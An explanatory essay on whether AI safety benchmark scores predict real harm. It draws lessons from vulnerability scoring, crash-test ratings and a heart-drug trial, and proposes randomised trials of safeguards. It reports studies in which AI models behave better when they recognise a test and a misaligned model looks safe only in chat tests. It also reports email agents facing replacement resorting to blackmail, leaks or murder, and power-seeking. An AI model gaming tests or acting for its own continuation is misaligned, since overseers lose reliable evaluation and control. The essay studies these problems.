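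So the study supports a weak form of the predictive claim, with graded misbehaviour substituted for harm. It doesn't test the common-cause claim, because the researchers measured the same behaviour twice instead of looking for a property that causes both a score and a harm. It doesn't support the intervention claim either, because they observed releases that differed in many ways at once.

Within those limits, the method avoids two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks: the prompts are ones people really typed, and the model seldom has a reason to suspect a test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

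Outsiders can make similar forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less, which is well short of reliable. But an independent researcher could use WildChat to score assistants from several companies on the same conversations, and a test against incidents needs scores of that kind.

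### Severity scores for software flaws

Computer security has a longer record of testing scores against events. Companies can't fix every vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in, at once, so they rank them. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades severity from 0 to 10, with 10 the most severe. Its components describe how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how much damage an attack could do. The US government advised organisations to use CVSS in deciding what to fix first.

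*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested CVSS with the design that researchers had used to link smoking and lung cancer. The cases were vulnerabilities that attackers had used, and the controls were similar vulnerabilities from a US government database. A preliminary version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), reports that the database held 49,599 vulnerabilities and that the security company Symantec had detected attacks on 1,277.

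Before any matching, the figures show a clear gradient:

| CVSS score | Vulnerabilities | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Under 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

Attackers used the vulnerabilities with the highest CVSS scores seven times as often as those with the lowest. That would be a good result for a benchmark meant to predict AI incidents, but CVSS was still a poor guide to what needed fixing. A company that fixed every vulnerability with a score of 6 or more would have fixed 79% of those attackers used, but also 56% of those they didn't use. Symantec detected no attacks on more than nine in ten of the vulnerabilities in the top group.

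In the case-control comparison, Allodi and Massacci estimate that fixing vulnerabilities by CVSS score alone reduces risk by about 3%, which they call negligible. The reduction could rise to as much as 60% if defenders also considered whether a vulnerability was in the kits of ready-made attacks that criminals sell and whether somebody had published code demonstrating an attack on it. Symantec had detected attacks on 76% of the vulnerabilities in the kits, 4% of those outside the kits that had published demonstration code, and 2% of the rest.

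The matching may have adjusted for too much. The 2013 version took control variables from the components of CVSS itself. Cases and controls that are alike in those components will tend to have similar scores, so the comparison will understate the association it is supposed to measure. Symantec's records also cover only attacks on software that its customers run, and they leave out attackers who target one company by hand. Neither problem makes CVSS a good guide to what attackers will do, because the unmatched figures already show that it produces many false alarms.

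CVSS was designed to describe how bad an attack could be, but people used it to predict whether an attack would happen. A flaw can be rated severe even if nobody runs the program that contains it. Similarly, an AI benchmark that measures the worst a system could do doesn't measure how likely the system is to do it.

### A score built to predict attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each vulnerability, the probability that attackers will use it in the next 30 days. Its developers train it on records of real attacks and have published its estimates daily since 2021. The first version used 16 variables and the third about 1,500.

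Empirical Security maintains EPSS, and its *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the score with the common rule of fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more. The company set the EPSS threshold so that both rules would catch about the same share of the vulnerabilities that attackers used in the following 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all vulnerabilities flagged | Share of attacked vulnerabilities caught | Share of flagged vulnerabilities attacked |
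|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | about the same | 47% |

The CVSS rule catches about 1.5 times as many attacked vulnerabilities as flagging the same number at random would, and EPSS catches about 12 times as many.

The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The third version slowly lost accuracy over two years as conditions changed, so EPSS needs continual retraining.

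These figures come from the developer, which sells support for the score. The test may also be fairly easy, because attackers use about 12,000 vulnerabilities in a typical month and many of those will be the same ones as the month before. But a company with a new vulnerability needs to know whether attackers will start using it.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found that EPSS often gave no strong warning before a vulnerability was listed as exploited. They checked the monthly EPSS scores of the 1,226 vulnerabilities in a catalogue of known attacks kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Before entering the catalogue, only 19.9% had ever reached a probability of 50%, and 22.4% had no score.

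This is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose EPSS gives each of 100 vulnerabilities a probability of 10%, and attackers then use ten of them. The scores are perfectly calibrated, even though none of the ten reached 50%. The sample also included only vulnerabilities that attackers had used, so their scores couldn't be compared with those of unused ones. In a separate sample of 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, CVSS seemed to do better, giving 12 of the 13 attacked ones a score of at least 7, but it gave more than half of the whole sample a score that high. The complaint about missing scores is fair, though some of those vulnerabilities may have been under attack before anybody published them, and no score could have warned of that.

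### A frozen score and a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a much better test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each vulnerability's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication and removed the vulnerabilities already in CISA's catalogue. Then they took the top 5% of vulnerabilities by each score and counted how many entered the catalogue in the next 180 days. Using scores from before the outcome protects the test against reverse causation.

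| Published | Vulnerabilities | Picks per score | Later entered the catalogue | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Picking at random would have caught two of the 40. In the 2025 group, EPSS caught 14 vulnerabilities that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught 3 that EPSS missed. If the two scores were equally good and the vulnerabilities independent, a split that uneven would occur about one time in 80. The 2026 group has too few events to show which score is better.

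The CVSS result depends on an arbitrary choice among tied vulnerabilities. CVSS scores have one decimal place, and thousands of vulnerabilities share a score of 9.8, so the score alone couldn't determine which of them belonged in the top 5%. Martinuz and Ceravolo picked the earliest published ones, which filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the 2025 group. With the best possible choice, CVSS would have caught 9, still well short of 16. In the 2026 group, it could have caught from 1 to 5. Safety benchmarks on which most models pass nearly every prompt have the same problem, so a study of them should report how much the result depends on the way ties are broken.

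The results also depended on who assigned the scores. Most of the CVSS scores came from organisations outside the government database, including software makers. When the researchers removed those scores, CVSS caught one vulnerability in the 2025 group and none in the 2026 group.

Some of EPSS's apparent predictions may have been responses to attacks that had already begun. The catalogue gives the date on which CISA listed a vulnerability, which can be later than the first attack. One vulnerability from December 2025 had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days, and CISA listed it in March 2026. The score may have risen because an attack had become likely or because attacks were already under way. The sepsis score that used antibiotics as an input had the same weakness. An early rise in the score helps a company decide what to fix in either case, but only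 a rise before the first attack shows that EPSS can predict attacks.

The evidence supports the predictive claim for EPSS, with two limits. More than half of the vulnerabilities that later entered the catalogue were on neither list, and the records count attempted attacks, which may have done no damage. When companies respond to a high score by fixing the flaw, they prevent damage, but attackers often keep trying, so these fixes distort a count of attempts less than they would a count of losses.

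### Crash-test ratings

Crash-test ratings for cars are the best example of a safety score that researchers have compared with deaths. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, crashes new models under fixed conditions and awards up to five stars. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars from "poor" to "good".

Comparisons of injury rates between car models are confounded by differences in who drives them and how. For example, young men may prefer one model and drive it fast, while retired couples buy another. Swedish researchers avoided most of this confounding by studying crashes between two cars. Both cars are on the same road in the same weather, so a difference in injuries is more likely to come from the cars.

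Suppose model M has been in many two-car crashes. In 30 of them both drivers were hurt, in 20 only M's driver, and in 45 only the other driver. The risk for M's drivers relative to the others is

(30 + 20) / (30 + 45) = 0.67.

Crashes in which nobody was hurt don't enter the calculation. That is a great convenience, because the police never hear about many of them.

Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall used this method in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002). Cars with three or four stars had about a 30% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating. Anders Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall repeated the comparison in 2010 with five-star and two-star cars. The five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury (±2.5 percentage points), a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury (±8) and a 68% lower risk of death (±32).

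The benefit seems to grow with the severity of the injury, which makes sense for a test that simulates a violent crash. But the estimate for deaths is uncertain, and the true figure could be about half as large. The rating would have looked unimpressive in a study that counted only minor injuries, and a precise estimate based on deaths alone would have required data from far more crashes.

The paired method has biases. In a collision, the heavier car slows down less abruptly, so its driver is safer and the other driver is in more danger. If cars with more stars are also heavier, researchers have to adjust for weight. A very stiff car can also have a better ratio because it injures people in the other car. Drivers' ages differ too, and an older driver is more likely to die in the same crash. And since the method only looks at crashes, it can't show whether a car helps its driver avoid one.

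A 2011 IIHS study by Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund compared drivers' risk of death when another vehicle struck the driver's side of the car, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor, the risk was 49% lower in cars rated marginal, 64% lower in cars rated acceptable and 70% lower in cars rated good. All the cars had side airbags as standard equipment, so the presence of airbags doesn't explain the differences. Newer designs may have had other improvements that the test didn't measure and the adjustments wouldn't account for.

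The studies cover two countries and use different rating systems and designs. Their results point in the same direction and their main weaknesses differ, so together they are fairly good evidence for the predictive claim. The common-cause claim is also unusually plausible because the mechanism is physical. A passenger compartment that keeps its shape in the laboratory will tend to keep it on the road, and a car can't behave differently because it is being tested, although its manufacturer can design it for the test.

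### What made these tests possible

Researchers could test CVSS, EPSS and crash ratings with ordinary statistics because they had the kind of data that nobody has yet assembled for AI assistants.

| | Software vulnerabilities | Cars | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many events | Attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month | Roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States alone | 362 recorded incidents in 2025, for all kinds of AI |
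| A denominator | A public list of published vulnerabilities, attacked or not | The other car in each crash, or all drivers in similar crashes | Amount of use, which companies seldom publish in detail |
| A fixed score | Archived scores for every day | A rating tied to a design that stays on the road for years | Benchmark results for models that developers keep updating |
| Reliable records | Attacks that security software logs automatically | Police reports and official records of deaths | Mostly press reports |

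Even so, strict criteria left the vulnerability researchers with few events to study. Martinuz and Ceravolo began with more than 50,000 vulnerabilities and ended with 51 that entered the catalogue after the scores were frozen. Researchers who study only new, serious and clearly attributable AI incidents can expect an even steeper drop.

The records need not be mandatory. A company's security products log attempted attacks on its software whether or not journalists cover them, even though no law requires the company to report every attempt. Police reports on crashes have a similar advantage, since officers write them regardless of the car's safety rating.

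OpenAI's replay method tests every model on the same conversations and counts them, so failures can be expressed as a rate. It doesn't record what happened to the user afterwards. That record will be easiest to get for financial transactions. A bank whose AI agent handles payments knows how many payments the agent made, which version made them and which ones customers later disputed. If the bank also kept the safety score each version had on the day it went into service, it could compare scores with losses without waiting for news reports.

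## Whether raising a score would reduce harm

Cars with good crash-test ratings protect their drivers better, and software flaws with high EPSS scores are more likely to be exploited by attackers. Neither finding establishes the intervention claim, which is that changing a system to improve its score would reduce harm. Developers rely on that claim when they train a model to do well on a benchmark. In the 1980s, heart researchers tested a similar claim in a randomised trial.

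### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which come before the main pumping chamber has filled. Survivors who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, which is that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

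The trial enrolled heart-attack survivors with at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried one or more of three drugs on each of 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and doctors randomly assigned only these patients to that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the treatment group was therefore taking a drug that had already suppressed their extra beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

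| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The researchers continued with the third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up that also ended early, after too many patients died in the first two weeks of treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

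Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a study that counted only these milder events would have found the drugs harmless. Doctors would also have had trouble noticing the problem in their own practice, because some heart-attack survivors die suddenly even without the drugs.

### Prentice's criteria

The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement researchers use in place of the outcome they care about when judging whether a treatment works. For AI, the treatment is a safety intervention such as training on refusals, the surrogate is the risk score, and the outcome is harm.

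The statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do in the same year as the trial's first results. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined it as a measurement for which a test of "no effect of treatment" is also a valid test of "no effect on the true outcome". The conditions that make this work use rates over time, but a simpler version is:

1. P(harm | score, treatment) = P(harm | score). Once you know a system's score, knowing whether it had the intervention tells you nothing more about harm.
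2. P(harm | score) is not the same for every score.
3. The intervention's effects on the score don't cancel out, leaving the average risk unchanged.

The first condition, that the score must capture the intervention's whole effect on harm, is the demanding one. The heart drugs failed it, because patients whose extra beats had disappeared should have been at lower risk, yet they died more often. A noisy score will usually fail it too. If two assistants both refuse 90% of requests in a test, but only one has had refusal training, the trained one will probably refuse more often in real use, so knowing which one was trained adds information that the score missed.

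Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Smoking records could stand in for lung cancer in a trial of two anti-smoking courses, but not in a trial of pills meant to prevent the cancer. Similarly, a refusal rate might stand in for harm when comparing two ways of training refusals. It would not show the benefit of account monitoring, which can prevent fraud without changing any test answers.

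### Why one dataset is not enough

Scores and incident records from assistants on the market can support the second condition. The first also requires comparing assistants with and without the intervention, and companies that adopt an intervention differ in other ways from those that don't.

Even a single randomised trial can't establish that raising a score would reduce harm. Random assignment makes the trained and untrained groups alike at the start, but it doesn't set their scores, which are measured afterwards. Suppose researchers compare trained and untrained assistants that all passed the test. The untrained ones passed because they were already cautious, while some of the trained ones passed only because of the training. Those assistants may differ in many other ways that affect harm. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and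 colleagues, 2023) points out that this confounding remains despite randomisation.

The condition also requires a difference to be zero, and a small study that finds no difference is weak evidence that it is zero. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

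### The surrogate paradox

In the heart trial, the treatment improved the surrogate, and a better surrogate was associated with a better outcome, but the treatment made the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the "surrogate paradox". Suppose researchers randomly choose 100 of 200 assistants for refusal training.

| | Assistants that pass the test | Incidents per million conversations if they pass | Incidents per million if they fail | Average |
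|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40 | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Training | 80 | 7 | 14 | 8.4 |

Training doubles the number of assistants that pass, but it raises the average incident rate to 8.4. In both the trained and untrained groups, assistants that pass have about half the incident rate of those that fail. Someone who knew only the untrained group's rates would expect training to lower the average to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0.

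This could happen if the training taught assistants to refuse any question about overdoses, including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills. The score would not reflect that harm, because the test contains only harmful requests. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list two other routes to the paradox. Confounding may produce the association between score and harm, in which case improving the score does nothing to offset a harmful side effect. Or the intervention may help in some cases and hurt in others. For example, it might improve the scores of assistants in schools, where hardly anyone attempts fraud, while increasing the danger from assistants used by the general public.

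### Comparing effects across many trials

Medical researchers now usually validate a surrogate by collecting many randomised trials. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then check whether the first predicts the second. They usually measure how well it does so with R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that surrogate effects account for.

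Here are five invented trials of AI safeguards, with two possible sets of results. A lower misbehaviour rate is safer.

| Trial | Fall in misbehaviour rate (percentage points) | Fall in harm, good surrogate | Fall in harm, poor surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 4 | 9% | −3% (a rise) |
| 3 | 6 | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 8 | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 27% | 11% |
| R² | | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the safeguards still reduce harm by 9% on average, but you can't tell from the score which ones work. Even with the good surrogate, a small improvement in the score may not mean less harm. If a sixth safeguard lowered the misbehaviour rate by one point, the 95% prediction interval for the change in harm would run from a 6% increase to a 9% decrease.

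*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the two kinds of evidence conflict. Among breast-cancer patients given drug treatment before surgery, those with no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, treatments that cleared more tumours were hardly any better at preventing relapse and death (R² 0.03, 0 to 0.25). This is possibly because patients who respond well have milder disease anyway, or because doctors treat the remaining patients more aggressively after surgery, much as companies add safeguards to systems with bad scores.

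Survival without a relapse was a much better surrogate. In eight trials of another breast-cancer treatment, with 21,480 patients, effects on this surrogate predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00). A fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, and a fifth had died after about 13 years, so a trial that uses this surrogate can finish in about half the time.

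A metric's validation can also become outdated. When few other drugs existed for advanced bowel cancer, time to disease progression had an R² of 0.98 as a surrogate for survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, from a period with more alternative treatments, the R² was 0.46. AI systems and their safeguards change much faster than cancer drugs, so a benchmark validated this way in 2026 might need retesting by 2028.

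### More refusals, the same harm

A score can rise without much effect on harm because it gives weight to requests that users seldom make. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve harm, and suggest multiplying the rate at which a model carries out a type of request by how often people make it. They use refusal rates for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and request frequencies from the WildChat conversations, in which 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% were sexual. If training raised the refusal rate by 2.2 points in one of these categories, the overall score on a benchmark that weights them equally would rise by the same amount whichever category it was. In real use, the change would prevent 11 harmful replies per million requests of all kinds if it affected self-harm, and about 1,300 if it affected sexual content. The 11 replies about self-harm might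 still matter more, but the score doesn't show whether they do.

Harm can also move elsewhere. Suppose assistants A and B are each involved in 100 frauds a month. A's developer trains it to refuse more requests, and its frauds fall to 40, but 50 of the other 60 now go through B. A's own records show a 60% improvement, although total frauds have fallen by only 5%, from 200 to 190.

### Goodhart's law

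*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, states Goodhart's law in its usual form, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law came from economic policy and covers several kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | The model recognises the test and behaves better in it, or the company picks a lenient scorer | An independent scorer marks replies to real conversations |
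| Overfitting | The model learns to refuse the test's own prompts and close copies of them | Somebody writes new prompts with the same aim |
| A real change by another route | The model refuses everything about medicines, or has become too weak to finish a harmful task | Researchers count refused harmless requests, failed tasks and actual harm |

New prompts won't expose the last of these, because the model's behavior has changed in both real use and the test. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that symptoms alone don't identify the mechanism. A developer that sees a good score and a bad incident record has to investigate which failure it has.

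Some of the disappointment would occur without misconduct or training. If a score has a reliability of 0.6, an assistant that scores ten points above average has an expected true score only six points above average. The top scorer picked from a long list will therefore usually seem less impressive afterwards.

### When better scores carry over, and when they don't

In some recent experiments, training improved a model's behaviour only in the settings its developers checked. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes one in which researchers took a misaligned model (one with tendencies its developers didn't want) and gave it the usual training on people's ratings of its answers. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent.

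*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that safe behaviour may be unusually hard to transfer to new tasks. Its models learned to fly a quadcopter or use customer-management software by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. They copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teachers considerably less well than the unsafe ones. A developer who looked only at the training tasks would have overestimated the model's safety more than its competence.

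Safety training may even backfire. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites a test involving account deletion in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the same model without that training. This is only one case, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish that it is common.

There is also good evidence for the opposite view. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 3.6-27B write 14,274 exercises about ethical dilemmas, based on a document describing how it should behave. The model then trained on the answers it judged best. Every exercise was a single message, but the researchers tested the trained model as an agent on tasks with many steps.

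| Test | High means | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks | Dangerous | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Blackmail, leaks or murder by an email agent facing replacement | Dangerous | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Power-seeking | Dangerous | 56.6% | 19.7% |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks | Useful | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Overcautious | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The model became safer without refusing everything or losing the ability to act. Two other training methods also improved the email agent, to 11.6% and 27.2%, although the second had little effect on power-seeking.

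The results depended heavily on which score the researchers used for training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for following the document in general worsened its AgentHarm score to 26.7. Rewarding it only for meeting each exercise's specific marking rules improved AgentHarm to 16.1 but did little for the email agent. Multiplying the two rewards improved both results. A claim that "safety training works" should therefore include the training score as well as the method.

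Zhang and colleagues showed that training on a safety score can also improve results on a different kind of test. The later tests had fictional victims, so whether the improvement carries over to real injuries and losses is still unknown.

### Counting harms with and without a safeguard

To get trial-level evidence for AI, a developer could give a safeguard to randomly chosen users, count harms among users with and without it, and run the benchmark on both versions. A dozen such experiments, each with a different safeguard, would give a dozen pairs of effects to compare, one on the benchmark score and one on harm. In breast cancer, that many trials were enough to expose a poor surrogate.

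A staged rollout can serve the same purpose if the developer randomizes the order of regions or business customers. Assigning whole regions is also better for studying fraud, since a fraudster who gets the stricter version could open another account. The count should cover all fraud in the region, whichever assistant the fraudster used. Otherwise, fraud that moved from A to B would be counted as prevented.

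The size of each experiment depends on how common the harm is. Detecting a halving of the rate requires 68 incidents. The table shows how many conversations, split equally between the two versions, it would take to collect that many.

| Harm rate without the safeguard | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 91 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 910 million |

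If researchers hear about only a tenth of the harms, they need ten times as many conversations. Randomizing by region raises the number further, because people in the same region resemble each other.

These are large numbers for an academic study, but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Benchmarks can't measure harms this rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test with no failures should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts shift them by less than a factor of two. The main obstacle to a trial on real users is finding out who was harmed, because the conversation usually ends before any harm occurs.

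Fisher's standard allows a drug trial only when nobody can say with confidence which option is better. Applied to AI, it would rule out withholding a safeguard that clearly works, such as blocking detailed instructions for a nerve agent, but it would allow a trial of a filter that interrupts conversations about suicide. The filter might stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide, or it might cut off the only conversation a person was willing to have. People without the filter could therefore fare better, as patients without the drugs did in the heart trial.

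If a developer can't protect everyone on the first day, some people have to wait anyway, and choosing the order at random lets the developer compare harm with and without the protection. The experiment would still need an outside committee with the power to stop it early, like the one the heart researchers had. Consent is harder to get, because the victims of a fraud can't agree to take part as users can. That is a reason to test only additions to existing safeguards.

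### Trials so far

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned an AI safeguard to real users and compared injuries or losses between those with and without it. The closest examples each lack part of this design.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) measured real outcomes by giving randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot and tracking what happened at the doctor's. Using the chatbot lowered the chance of getting any prescription by 27 percentage points, raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 16, and lowered the chance of another visit within two weeks by 7. These are large effects on ordinary medical events, which suggests that comparing outcomes is feasible where clinics already keep records. But the experiment tested access to a chatbot rather than a safeguard, and fewer prescriptions are good only if the patients didn't need them.

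*First, do NOHARM* (2025) combines a medical safety benchmark with a randomised study of 101 doctors, who gave 606 responses to written cases. Doctors with AI help gave less harmful advice. This is unusually close to a test of a surrogate, because the study measured harm on the same kind of case as the benchmark. But because both rely on written cases, the study can't show whether either measure predicts injuries to patients.

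Studies of actual safeguards have not shown a reduction in harm to real people. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025), SHIELD, a second model that supervises companion chatbots, cut inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% while preserving 95% of appropriate interactions, but this result measures chatbot misbehaviour rather than harm to users. *EmoAgent* (2025) measured simulated patients' depression scores before and after conversations with a chatbot character. In one setting, its safeguard reduced the share who became markedly worse from 9.4% to zero. *Safety Nudges* (2026) showed 45 real chatbot users warnings about risks such as flattery and overconfidence. It measured their awareness and how they used the chatbots, and its sample would have been far too small to detect a change in harm.

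A bank that already records disputed payments could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning customers to one of two versions of its payment agent, only one of which asks for confirmation before unusual transfers, and counting the money lost in each group. If 1 payment in 1,000 goes wrong, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 91,000 payments, or somewhat more because each customer makes many payments. The bank would also have to count the payments customers abandon, because an agent could reduce losses just by completing fewer payments.
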